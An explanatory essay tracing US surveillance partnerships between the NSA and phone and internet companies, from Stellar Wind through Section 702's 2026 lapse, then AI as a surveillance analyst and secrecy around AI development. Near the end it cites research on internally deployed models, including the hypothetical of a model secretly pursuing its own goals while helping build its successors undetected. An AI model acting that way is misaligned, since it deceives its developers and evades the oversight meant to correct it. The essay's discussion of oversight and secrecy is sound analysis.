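Most of the telephone companies that the National Security Agency (NSA) approached after the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose to help, unlike Anthropic, which took its dispute with the Pentagon to court. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, and much of the world's traffic passed through these companies' American switches and cables. The most detailed account of how they joined is a 2009 draft report by the NSA Inspector General, which Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013. It identifies the companies only by the letters A to G.

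American carriers had helped the government with surveillance long before 2001. After the First World War, government codebreakers obtained telegrams by asking for them, as The Intercept's *History of U.S. Surveillance Shows Need for New Limits* (2015) recounts. From the 1940s to the 1970s, the major telegraph companies gave the government copies of every cable sent to or from the United States. Reason's *Minding Your Business* calls this project, Operation Shamrock, illegal. Officials had assured the companies that it was lawful, but according to Mieke Eoyang, a former congressional intelligence staffer, the companies were worried enough to seek immunity from prosecution.

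A Senate inquiry exposed Shamrock in 1975, and Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978. The act generally required the government to get an order from a secret court before intercepting communications on American soil for intelligence purposes. To get one, the government had to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent, such as a member of a terrorist group.

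### Letters from the NSA

On 4 October 2001, President George W. Bush declared an extraordinary emergency and secretly authorized the NSA to intercept the content of certain international calls and emails, including those of Americans, without a court order. The NSA could also collect metadata in bulk, meaning records of who contacted whom but not what they said. Bush renewed the authorization every 30 to 60 days for more than five years, according to a joint review by the Inspectors General of the Justice Department, the Defense Department, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2009). The NSA's cover name for the programme was Stellar Wind.

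Two companies volunteered to help before President Bush signed the authorization. One of them, Company B, had noticed odd calling patterns around the time of the attacks and offered the NSA its records, but the NSA had no authority to accept them and suggested that the company go to the FBI. After the authorization, the NSA approached Companies A, B and C, and all three agreed to help. Together they gave the agency access to about 81 per cent of international calls into and out of the United States. Companies A and B later also sent it records of every call on their long-distance and international networks, either hourly or daily.

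The NSA told the companies that taking part was voluntary. By December 2006, it had sent them 147 letters asking for help. In the first letters, it said that the president had authorized the request and that the attorney general agreed it was legal. Alberto Gonzales, Bush's White House counsel at the time, later told the Offices of Inspector General that it was important for the companies to know this.

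In March 2004, Justice Department lawyers concluded that one part of the programme, the bulk collection of internet metadata, was illegal. Bush's counsel approved the programme's renewal in place of the attorney general, and the NSA told the companies this in its next letters. Bush stopped the metadata collection a week later, but the rest of the programme continued.

Some companies held back. Company E's chief executive agreed to provide call records to help protect the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, but its top lawyer eventually decided against supporting the NSA. Company F's chief executive also agreed, but the company then stayed out because it feared lawsuits. When Company G wanted advice from outside lawyers, the NSA stopped seeking its help, because it thought that help was not worth the risk of telling more people about the programme.

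Company C kept cooperating, but in 2003, citing the same fear of lawsuits, it asked the attorney general for a written opinion and an order to comply, and received a letter with both. Fear of being sued was evidently the main reason companies questioned the programme.

### What Mark Klein saw

In 2003 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician in San Francisco, learned of another part of the partnership, a locked room in an AT&T building that only people cleared by the NSA could enter. AT&T had installed splitters on fibre-optic cables that linked its network to other internet carriers. These divided the light in each cable, so that one copy of the traffic continued to its destination and an identical copy went to the room, known as Room 641A.

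In January 2006, Klein took AT&T's wiring documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The EFF used them in *Hepting v. AT&T*, a lawsuit on behalf of AT&T's customers. The documents were strong evidence that AT&T was copying large amounts of ordinary internet traffic. They could not show how much of it the NSA kept, because Klein never saw what data left the room.

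### From letters to court orders

The New York Times revealed the warrantless wiretapping in December 2005. One company then told the NSA that it no longer wanted to hand over call records unless a court compelled it to. Government lawyers turned to Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress had passed weeks after the attacks. That section let the FBI ask the secret court for business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that every American's call records were relevant, since analysts could not know in advance which ones would matter.

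The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court first ordered phone companies to give the National Security Agency their call records in bulk on 24 May 2006, and it renewed the order about every 90 days. The records showed the numbers, time and length of each call, including local calls between Americans, but not what anyone said. Analysts could search the records only if they had reasonable suspicion that a number was linked to terrorism. They could then look at that number's contacts, the contacts' contacts, and one step further. If each number had 40 different contacts, a single search could reach more than 65,000 others (40 + 40² + 40³).

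According to the NSA Inspector General, the order gave the NSA "essentially" the same power it had before, although fewer people could see the data and the Justice Department supervised it more closely. The company had gained legal protection without its customers learning anything more.

Orders for the content of calls and emails were more restrictive. When the court took over this part of the programme in January 2007, the number of foreign phone numbers and email addresses under surveillance fell from 11,000 to 3,000. The administration asked Congress to change the law, and in August Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary law that let the government monitor people abroad through American companies without individual court orders. Section 702 of FISA replaced it in July 2008.

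Under Section 702, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify each year what kinds of foreign intelligence they want to collect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the certifications and the rules for choosing targets and handling data, but not each target. Targets must be foreigners whom officials reasonably believe to be abroad, but they need not be suspected terrorists, and the government can also collect messages Americans send them. The government reported 89,138 targets for 2013, far more than a court could examine one by one.

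### PRISM and upstream collection

The government collects communications under Section 702 in two ways. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, describes both in detail in its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014).

PRISM collects messages from companies that deal directly with users, such as email providers. The government sends a company a written directive that compels it to help, then sends it the email addresses or other identifiers of the government's targets. The company must hand over messages to or from those accounts. The NSA receives all of this material, and the CIA and FBI receive some of it.

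Upstream collection covers telephone calls as well as internet traffic, which is collected from the internet's main cables with the compelled help of the companies that run them. At the time of the board's report, it could pick up an email that mentioned a target's address, even if the target had neither sent nor received it. It could also pick up a whole bundle of messages if one of them contained the address. Only the NSA received the raw material. In 2011 the secret court said that upstream accounted for about 9 per cent of the internet communications collected under Section 702. PRISM supplied the rest.

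The first news reports about PRISM, in June 2013, said that the agencies had direct access to the servers of nine American internet companies. An NSA slide had described collection "directly from the servers", but the companies denied this, and the board's account supports them. In 2015 an adviser to the European Union's highest court still described PRISM as "unrestricted access to mass data", a claim that the Future of Privacy Forum (2015) traced partly to incorrect press stories. Under PRISM, a company sees which accounts the government asks for and can challenge a directive, which would be impossible if officials searched its servers themselves.

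How much the NSA can see through upstream is still disputed. EFF argued in Common Dreams' *Flawed Oversight Board Report Endorses NSA's General Warrants* (2014) that the government had access to nearly all internet communications. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2016) reported later evidence suggesting that the network companies do the filtering themselves and so hand over less than critics had suspected. Patrick Toomey, a civil liberties lawyer, was not reassured, and compared this to a phone company listening to every call and giving the government only those linked to a suspect.

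### Yahoo's defeat in the secret court

In 2007, Yahoo refused a directive under the Protect America Act to hand over user data, arguing that it violated users' constitutional rights. The government took the company to the secret court, which ordered it to comply the following spring. The Week's *Yahoo was told to give user data to U.S. government* reports that after Yahoo decided to appeal, the government threatened it with a fine of $250,000 a day. The fine would double every week, according to a May 2008 document described in ITPro's *Yahoo reveals fine threats of up to $250,000 by US government*.

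The fine would have been $1.75 million in the first week, which Yahoo could easily afford. But because it doubled each week, the total would have passed Yahoo's 2007 profit of about $660 million during the ninth week and reached about $1.79 billion after ten. An appeal can take months, so the fine could have ruined Yahoo before the court ruled.

Yahoo began to comply and lost its appeal in August 2008. ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine* reports that the government, with the court's permission, then showed documents from the case to other technology companies to persuade them to cooperate. Those companies could therefore learn that Yahoo had resisted and failed, but its users did not know it had resisted. The court did not release most of the documents until 2014. In a company statement quoted by PBS, Yahoo's general counsel, Ron Bell, said they showed "how we had to fight every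 step of the way".

### Qwest's disputed claim

Joseph Nacchio, the former chief executive of the telephone company Qwest, says the government punished the company for refusing to help the NSA by denying it valuable secret contracts. In court papers unsealed in 2007, he claimed that at a meeting in February 2001, more than six months before the attacks, the NSA had made a request he thought was illegal.

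Nacchio had a strong motive to say this. A jury had convicted him of insider trading for selling shares while he knew Qwest was likely to miss its financial targets. His defence was that he had expected the secret contracts to make up the shortfall. The government denied retaliating. The judge kept most of the classified evidence out of the trial, so no court has tested the claim. Better evidence supports a separate report, by USA Today in 2006, that Qwest refused to hand over call records without a court order after the attacks.

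The NSA Inspector General's draft cannot settle the matter because it does not name the companies. Qwest was the main local telephone company in Salt Lake City, so it may well have been Company E. If so, Nacchio was the chief executive who agreed to help in February 2002. That would not disprove his story about the previous year, but it would make him a less consistent opponent of the NSA. In Anthropic's case, Judge Lin could rely on what officials had written about their own motives, but nobody has published anything similar about Qwest.

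### Retroactive immunity

By 2008, AT&T and other carriers faced about forty lawsuits over the warrantless programme. The government had asked Judge Vaughn Walker to dismiss *Hepting* to protect state secrets, but he had refused. One federal law set minimum damages of $1,000 for each customer whose records a company had illegally disclosed, so a successful claim on behalf of ten million customers could in theory have cost $10 billion.

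Congress protected the companies from these lawsuits in the same act that created Section 702. Judges had to dismiss a lawsuit if the attorney general certified that the president had authorized the company's help after the attacks and that officials had told the company in writing that its help was legal, as the NSA's letters had done. The judge had to check that evidence supported the certification, but did not have to decide whether the surveillance had been legal. Walker dismissed *Hepting* and most of the other lawsuits in June 2009, and an appeals court upheld his decision in 2011.

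Supporters of immunity had a fair argument. The companies had acted in an emergency, on the attorney general's written assurances, and could not disclose those assurances to defend themselves. Billions of dollars in damages would have punished their shareholders for the president's decision. Without immunity, companies might also have hesitated to answer even legal requests in the next emergency. Customers could still sue the government, as they did in *Jewel v. NSA* in September 2008.

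Companies could still refuse on principle, but immunity made refusing much less attractive by removing their best financial reason for it, the risk of lawsuits. That risk had kept Company F out of the programme altogether and led Company C to demand a legal opinion. After 2008, a company that received a doubtful request could reasonably expect Congress to protect it from lawsuits if the programme became public. Section 702 also gave companies immunity for any help they provided under a directive, and the government paid them for that help. Yahoo, by contrast, had paid for lawyers, faced a potentially ruinous fine and received no public credit when it resisted.

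### How informal help avoids legal limits

*All the President's Spies* (2008), by the law professor Jon Michaels, argues that informal cooperation with companies let intelligence agencies avoid oversight by Congress and the courts. The constitutional ban on unreasonable searches generally binds officials, not private companies. An agency usually needs a warrant or another formal demand to compel a company to hand over data. That demand leaves a record and may require a judge's approval. If the company volunteers the data, there may be nothing for a judge to approve or Congress to review. Michaels found similar arrangements outside telecommunications, including at the delivery company FedEx and the money-transfer company Western Union.

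The FBI's dealings with telephone companies show how casual this cooperation could become. Between 2003 and 2006, the FBI obtained call records with "exigent letters", which claimed an emergency and promised that formal legal papers would follow. Three telephone companies had employees working inside the FBI's offices with access to company databases, according to an official report quoted by the blog emptywheel. These employees were the people best placed to question a request, but the DOJ Inspector General's *Review of the FBI's Use of Exigent Letters* (2010) found that they often wrote the letters themselves. One put an icon on his computer desktop to produce them more quickly.

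Federal law already restricted what telephone and internet companies could voluntarily tell the government about their customers, so the carriers worried about lawsuits over their informal cooperation. But customers could not enforce those limits until they knew about the programme, and by the time many of them sued, Congress was ready to intervene.

Companies can also obstruct surveillance. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein calls them "surveillance intermediaries" in an article of that name, which acknowledges the "handshake agreements" that AT&T and Verizon made with the government. But *Developments in the Law* (2018) explains that a company standing between an agency and its users can make surveillance slower and harder, whether or not that benefits the public. Michaels thought the law could turn the government's dependence on companies into a safeguard by giving companies reasons to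 insist on proper procedure. The 2008 act required written directives but left companies with little reason to contest them.

### The case for the programmes

Congress and the courts had some knowledge of the programmes. The White House began briefing selected members of Congress on Stellar Wind on 25 October 2001, and the joint review counted 49 such briefings. The secret court's presiding judge also knew about it from January 2002. But Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney in 2003 that he could not evaluate the programme because he could not consult his staff or lawyers. The NSA's inspector general learned of it only in August 2002, ten months after it began.

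Section 702 has a stronger claim to democratic approval. Congress passed it after a long public debate, when the warrantless wiretapping was already front-page news, and renewed it in 2012. The oversight board found no evidence of intentional abuse under Section 702, and the Offices of Inspector General noted that the NSA's inspector general had reached the same conclusion about Stellar Wind. Neither finding rules out undetected abuse or serious mistakes.

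Section 702 has also helped to stop at least one serious attack. In 2009 the NSA was monitoring the email address of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States wrote to it, urgently asking for advice on making explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi and arrested him before he could bomb the New York subway as planned. The oversight board judged the information from Section 702 valuable and effective overall.

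The evidence for the other programmes is much weaker. As emptywheel notes, the joint review found that the CIA never systematically assessed whether Stellar Wind worked, and CIA officials told the inspectors that they could rarely credit a success to that programme alone. In a separate report, the oversight board could not identify any case involving a threat to the United States in which the Section 215 telephone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. By then, the government had been collecting those records under court orders for more than seven years.

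## What disclosure changed in the surveillance partnerships and what it did not

On 5 June 2013 the Guardian published a secret court order that told a Verizon subsidiary to give the NSA its customers' call records every day. Edward Snowden had given it to journalists, along with a large number of other NSA documents he had copied. Because a judge had signed the order, the collection became much harder to deny. USA Today had described it seven years earlier, but officials would not confirm the report, and Congress went on renewing the law behind the collection. As late as March 2013, the director of national intelligence answered "No, sir" when Senator Ron Wyden asked him in public whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans.

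### The board, the court and Congress

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in 2004, but the board had no full-time chairman until May 2013. In a January 2014 report, the board found little value in the bulk collection of telephone records, and three of its five members concluded that Section 215 did not authorize it. In a second report that July, the board found much value in the Section 702 programme and judged its core lawful. The board's rejection of one programme was more credible because it had been willing to approve the other.

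In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 did not allow bulk collection. The judges reasoned that if every American's call records counted as "relevant", the word would mean almost nothing. They did not decide whether the programme violated the Constitution. The American Civil Liberties Union could bring the case because it was a Verizon customer and the leaked order covered its calls.

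Congress passed the USA Freedom Act on 2 June 2015, and bulk collection under Section 215 ended that November. After that, the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed the secret court's approval to request those linked to a particular number. It could collect records up to two steps from that number instead of three. If each number had 40 different contacts, one request would reach 1,640 other numbers, down from more than 65,000. The act also required the government to publish yearly statistics and to release the secret court's important opinions, at least in summary.

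In 2018 the NSA deleted all the records it had received under the new, smaller programme, because companies had sent some that it had no right to hold. It soon stopped using the programme. The oversight board later reported that the new programme had cost $100 million and led to one significant investigation.

### How partners became opponents

The internet companies learned from the leaks that the NSA was also taking their data without asking. In October 2013 the Washington Post reported that the NSA and its British counterpart had tapped the private links that Google and Yahoo each used between their own data centres abroad. Both companies began encrypting those links. Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and others also sued for permission to publish how many secret orders they received, and in January 2014 the government let them publish the numbers in broad ranges.

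Apple went further that September, changing the iPhone's software so that even Apple could no longer extract data from a locked phone. WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption in 2016. Only the sender and recipient can read a message encrypted this way, so the company cannot hand over its contents, even under a legal order.

In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. The FBI wanted Apple to write software that removed this limit so it could try every possible code. Apple refused, arguing that the same software would endanger other customers. The Justice Department dropped the case in March after paying someone else to break into the phone, so no higher court ruled on whether a company must write such software.

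### When companies resist and when they do not

Alan Rozenshtein's *Surveillance Intermediaries* explains how technology companies resist government surveillance. They insist on correct legal procedure, go to court, design products that make surveillance harder, and lobby and campaign against the government's policies. He thinks this can strengthen other checks, because lawsuits give judges disputes to decide and public campaigns give Congress a reason to examine those policies.

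The companies resisted partly to protect their sales. Apple earned nearly two-thirds of its revenue outside the United States in 2015, and Section 702 targets foreigners. That October, the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement that thousands of companies had used to transfer Europeans' data to America, largely because of the Snowden disclosures.

Telephone carriers had less to gain from it because most of their customers were American, they depended on federal licences, and the government was a large customer. Legal protection mattered more to them than their reputation abroad. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026), some carriers warned in early 2026 that they might stop collecting data if Section 702 expired, because customers could sue them. AT&T's chief executive, John Stankey, said he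 personally thought the law needed reform. This was a notable change for the company that had housed Room 641A, but he did not refuse to cooperate.

The internet companies did not always resist either. Reuters reported in 2016 that Yahoo, which had fought the government in 2007 and 2008, had secretly built software in 2015 to scan all its customers' incoming email for American intelligence agencies. Yahoo called the report misleading. In 2018 Apple moved its Chinese customers' cloud data to a company owned by a provincial government in China, because Chinese law required local storage and Apple wanted to stay in the market. A company's resistance seems to depend heavily on whether its customers can find out what it does and whether it can do without the government's goodwill.

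### What the reforms left in place

Congress renewed Section 702 in January 2018 and again in April 2024. In 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target, after its analysts repeatedly broke the rules for searching them, and the 2024 law banned such collection. But the same law widened the range of companies the government can compel to help. The old definition covered phone companies, email providers and similar services. After the secret surveillance court ruled that one company fell outside it, Congress added any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels and restaurants. Wyden called this a terrifying expansion of surveillance. The Justice Department promised to use the new definition narrowly, but the public cannot check that promise because the type of company involved is classified.

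The number of foreigners under surveillance has also grown, from 89,138 in 2013 to 349,823 in 2025, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). In 2025 the secret court approved drug trafficking as a new subject for collection. *FISA* (Grayer, 2026) notes that the oversight board has also mentioned a "highly sensitive technique" that the government has had authority to use only since 2022, but the public does not know what it is.

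Agencies can avoid Section 702 by buying data. The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. Many phone apps collect similar information and sell it to data brokers, and agencies have argued that they need no warrant for something anyone can buy. The NSA confirmed in January 2024 that it bought some records of Americans' internet use. The House voted that April to ban such purchases without a court order, but the Senate never voted on the bill. The government is the brokers' customer, so they have no reason to resist as Apple did.

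The oversight board has been much weaker since January 2025. In 2023, its three Democratic-appointed members recommended requiring the secret court's approval for searches for Americans' messages in the Section 702 data. The House rejected a similar proposal in a 212–212 tie in April 2024. President Trump dismissed those three members a week after he returned to office, which left the board with one member and no quorum. A judge ruled two of the dismissals illegal, but an appeals court suspended his decision.

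The board's staff kept working, and in April 2026 they reported that the 2024 reforms were having their intended effect, according to MLex's *PCLOB says FISA reforms creating positive privacy, civil liberties effects* (2026). They may be right, but a staff report has less authority than a vote of members from both parties, and the staff had just seen what happened to three of those members.

### Counting the FBI's searches for Americans

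The FBI does not need a warrant to search for an American's name, phone number or email address in the Section 702 data it receives. Past searches have covered protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, as a coalition of civil liberties groups complained in a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*.

UPI reported that the first official count, published in April 2022, was 3,394,053 searches in twelve months. About 1.9 million of them came from one investigation in which the FBI looked for possible victims of foreign hackers. The law firm newsletter *FBI Warrantless Searches of U.S. Persons under FISA Over-Reported* (2022) argued that headlines about millions of searches misled readers.

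The following year the FBI began counting each search term only once, however often anyone used it, and recalculated the earlier figures to match. The figures below come from ODNI and, for 2021 and 2022, from The Record.

| Twelve months to the end of November | Unique search terms for Americans | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | |
| 2022 | 119,383 | −96% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
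| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

The change in method explains only a small part of the fall, because it lowered the 2021 figure by about 13 per cent. The hacking investigation explains more, but without it the 2021 figure would still be roughly a million search terms. In mid-2021 the FBI began to require a lawyer's approval for large groups of searches and changed its systems to make accidental searches of Section 702 data less likely. The 2024 law then banned most searches that looked only for evidence of a crime.

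The new figures can still understate or overstate how much the FBI searches for information about Americans. EPIC (2023), a privacy group, objected that they leave out repeated searches for the same term. They can also be too high, because one person may account for ten terms, and if the FBI runs 50 terms together, it counts all 50 even if only one belongs to an American.

A more serious problem emerged on 17 March 2026, when the secret court objected to filters in the agencies' search software, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. An analyst could search for a foreign target and then filter the results to show only that target's messages with a particular American. The court reportedly held that this was a search for the American, and so needed the same approval, written reason and record as any other search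 for an American.

*Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion article in Homeland Security News Wire, argues that the yearly counts left these searches out. Demand Progress, a campaign group, says the agencies kept no records from which anyone could reconstruct them. If both are right, nobody knows the true figures for recent years, and the FBI's claim that 98.9 per cent of its searches followed the rules may cover only those it recorded. The law required the government to publish the opinion or a summary by 13 September 2026, but it had not done so by late October. Congress had required this kind of disclosure after Snowden.

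### The lapse of 2026

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. The House had passed a renewal until 2029, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* The House then rejected a short extension 218 to 198. Nineteen Republicans and nearly all the Democrats voted against it, according to WSOC-TV's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*.

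The immediate cause was Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting director of national intelligence. Democratic leaders accused Pulte of being willing to search government databases for "alleged dirt" on Trump's enemies, as quoted in Axios' *House rejects last-ditch FISA extension ahead of Friday deadline* (2026). Some of them had supported Section 702 for years, partly because they trusted the people who ran it.

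The surveillance continued anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the secret court's existing orders remain valid until they expire in March 2027. Companies must still obey the directives they have received, and they keep their immunity from lawsuits. In November Jay Clayton, who had replaced Pulte, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. The carriers had threatened to stop cooperating if they lost their legal protection, but they evidently decided they still had it.

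After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, urged colleagues to renew Section 702 before the new members arrived. Himes told Republicans they would get "a very different 702" if they waited (Mother Jones, *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program*, 2026). Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). The expiry date thus gave Congress real bargaining power, though it had not yet stopped any surveillance.

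### Whether the correction came in time

There are good reasons to say that American democracy corrected itself. An official board condemned the bulk collection of phone records, a court ruled it illegal and Congress ended it. Companies that had secretly helped the government later fought it in public. According to official figures, the FBI's searches for Americans fell by more than 99 per cent between 2021 and 2025.

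But the public correction began nearly twelve years after Bush's first authorization, and bulk collection of phone records lasted fourteen years. The correction also depended on one contractor who was willing to break the law. Overseers inside the system had acted earlier, and in 2009 the secret court restricted the NSA's access to the phone records after learning of repeated violations. But none of these overseers told the public, and the collection continued.

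The fall in FBI searches is the best evidence that correction can happen without a leak. In November 2020, the secret court ordered the FBI to report its searches, and the FBI started to tighten its rules the next summer, before the public had seen any figures. However, Snowden's leak prompted the law that made the government publish the court's important opinions, so it may have made later leaks less necessary.

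The correction also went furthest where the agencies had the least to lose. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records, which had barely helped any investigation. It kept Section 702, which contributed to 63 per cent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *FISA 702 Headlines* (2026). That figure comes from the government, in a document meant to win renewal, but it suggests why the programme survived. Surveillance programmes are harder to correct when they are useful, and AI could make many of them more useful.

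### AI as the analyst

The agencies have long collected more than their staff can read. In 2011 the secret court said the NSA was acquiring more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702. If each contained 300 words, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 2,500 years to read them all. A language model would have to process about 100 billion tokens (the pieces of words that models work with) to read the same text, which would cost $100,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens. Even at ten times that price, the NSA could easily afford it.

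A shortage of analysts has limited surveillance in practice, and no law sets an equivalent limit if AI models do the reading. The models would not necessarily produce good intelligence. If a model read 250 million messages a year and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce 250,000 false alarms, which someone would have to check to avoid acting on mistakes.

The existing rules may also not cover this kind of use. They define a query as the use of terms to retrieve communications. An agency could ask a model to read everything a foreign target had sent and received, then summarize the information about the Americans involved, without anyone typing an American's name. Based on the court's reported ruling on filters, judges might treat this as a search, but only if they learned about it.

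Public evidence of such use so far comes mostly from immigration enforcement. In March 2025, news reports described a State Department programme called "Catch and Revoke", which used AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for signs of support for Hamas. The next month, the immigration enforcement agency gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for a system to help it choose and track people to deport. Reuters reported that officials had told some managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that Elon Musk's team was using AI to look for hostility to Trump in staff messages. The agency denied this. None of these cases involved Section 702 data. The coalition that wrote to Congress in November 2026 argued for reform partly by warning that AI was making it "cheaper and easier than ever" to analyse Americans' data, but it did not document a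 case.

Like email providers, AI developers hold their users' conversations. In October 2025 Forbes reported on the first publicly known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's records. Developers have foreign customers and reputations to protect, so they may well challenge broad demands as Apple and Google did. But they cannot easily copy WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption, because a chatbot normally has to process a message in readable form to answer it, which usually gives the company that runs it access to the text.

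The precedent is weakest when the developer supplies the model that analyzes the data. A phone company receives a demand for particular data and can object to it, while a developer that has installed a model on a classified network may never learn what the agency uses the model to analyze. The people under surveillance may not be the developer's customers, in which case they cannot punish it by leaving. The developer's best chance to object is therefore before it signs the contract, which is when Anthropic insisted on its limit on domestic surveillance.

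## Secrecy around AI research, incidents and government use

Congress and the courts mostly did not rein in the NSA's surveillance until the public learned about it. A partnership between the government and an AI developer could also go uncorrected if either one kept it secret.

### Shallow and deep secrets

David Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010) distinguishes between shallow and deep secrets. A secret is shallow when people know that officials are withholding something, even if they do not know what it is. It is deep when a small group of similar officials also conceals that the secret exists. The secret surveillance court's overdue opinion on search filters is a shallow secret, so campaigners can demand its release. Stellar Wind, the warrantless wiretapping programme, was a deep secret for more than four years.

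People who know about a shallow secret can sue, ask questions in Congress or vote against the officials who keep it. They can do none of this about a deep secret, because they don't know it exists. Unredacted's *What is deep secrecy* (2010) makes the same point about freedom of information requests, which are hard to write for records nobody knows about. Pozen adds that the keepers of a deep secret never have to give reasons for it. They may sincerely believe the public would approve, but they cannot find out without making the secret shallower.

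Most secrets fall between the two extremes. Pozen measures their depth by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. He imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign leader. A few Justice Department lawyers who heard of it might stop it, even if the public knew nothing. Something similar happened in 2004, when President Bush suspended part of Stellar Wind after Justice Department lawyers objected.

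Shallow secrets can be dangerous too. The law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon argues that scholars have paid too little attention to shallow secrets that hide illegal government conduct. Critics may know roughly what the government is doing and still fail to stop it, for instance because officials block a lawsuit by invoking the state secrets privilege.

### Laws that could close AI research

Officials have four main legal tools for keeping research secret, and none of them currently covers most of what AI developers do.

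Officials can keep some AI research secret by classifying it. Under a 2009 executive order, they can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces by or for it. This covers a developer's work under a military contract, but not a training method the developer discovers with its own money. A president could rewrite the order, but would probably need Congress to pass a law binding researchers who have no contract with the government.

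People who need classified information for their work must get a security clearance. The government vets them, and they agree not to share the information with anyone it has not approved. No law requires a clearance to train a commercial model, but clearances could become more common among AI developers without such a law. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends that agencies share classified intelligence about threats with AI developers. This could make models harder to steal, but more of the developers' staff would need clearances.

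Secrecy orders on patents can apply to private research, even to inventions made without government money, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must withhold a patent if the head of an agency decides that disclosing the invention would harm national security (Federal Register, 2025). The orders range from export restrictions to a ban on all disclosure.

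The latest official figures, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, show 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2024. The government had imposed 356 of them that year, nearly three times as many as the year before. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an unofficial web page that has since been updated, gives a total of 6,543 for 2025, after 102 new orders and 30 withdrawals. These numbers are consistent with the official 2024 total (6,471 + 102 − 30 = 6,543). *Your patent sucks*, another informal source, gives the same 2025 total and reports that only 18 of that year's orders applied to private inventors.

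It is unclear how many of these orders concern AI, partly because the government does not publish its current criteria, as the Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted. The act applies only when someone seeks a patent, so it does not cover training methods that a developer keeps as trade secrets.

The most far-reaching tool is the Atomic Energy Act's rule that information about nuclear weapons and nuclear material is "born secret", meaning it is restricted from its creation without an official having to review it. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government relied on the rule to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

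The rule affects AI today only where the subject is nuclear. A model that worked out part of a bomb design for a user could, in principle, create restricted information. Congress would have to pass a new law to cover AI research itself, and would struggle to define what that law restricted. Few people outside the government had a reason to study bomb design in 1946, but thousands of researchers around the world now work on the methods behind language models, and people also use these models to translate documents and write software.

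A centralized project could make much of AI research secret without any such law. If the government owned or controlled the research, officials could classify it under the existing order.

### Models that companies never release

A company can also keep a model secret by not releasing it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organization that developed it. They expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, above all to speed up AI research. Companies may never release some of those systems to the public, because they could lose their competitive advantage by doing so.

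Journalists, academics and rival companies can test a model and publish its faults only after its release, and before then they may not know that it exists. Stix and colleagues describe two dangers that could grow in these conditions. A model that secretly pursued its own goals might help to build its successors before anyone noticed, or a company whose models rapidly improved one another could gain enough power, undetected, to disrupt democratic institutions. Both dangers are hypothetical, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that very little is publicly known about how companies use their models internally. They note that many of the concerns would remain if the companies merged with a government project or the government soft-nationalized them.

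Existing laws may cover some internal use. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts, including some that had not passed, and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read to include internal use.

They also recommend that companies tell selected government agencies about their internal models, perhaps in exchange for energy and help with security. This would make the secret shallower by Pozen's measures, because more people, and more kinds of people, would know it. But it could also bring the government and the developers closer. If all those agencies answered to the president, the executive would know what the models could do while most of Congress and the public did not.

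### Kokotajlo's argument and the case for secrecy

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo worries that a leading company will automate its own AI research and tell only a few outsiders, mainly senior officials. Only a small group could then check whether the models were safe, and its members would be busy and under pressure to stay ahead. The same group would control the models, so hardly anyone else could notice if it abused them.

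If each person who examined a model had a 2 per cent chance of spotting a serious flaw, the chance that at least one of 20 people working independently would spot it is about 33 per cent (1 − 0.98²⁰). With 500 people, it would be almost certain. In practice, colleagues tend to share assumptions and miss the same things, so a few outsiders may help more than a larger staff would. Pozen's Justice Department lawyers are useful for the same reason.

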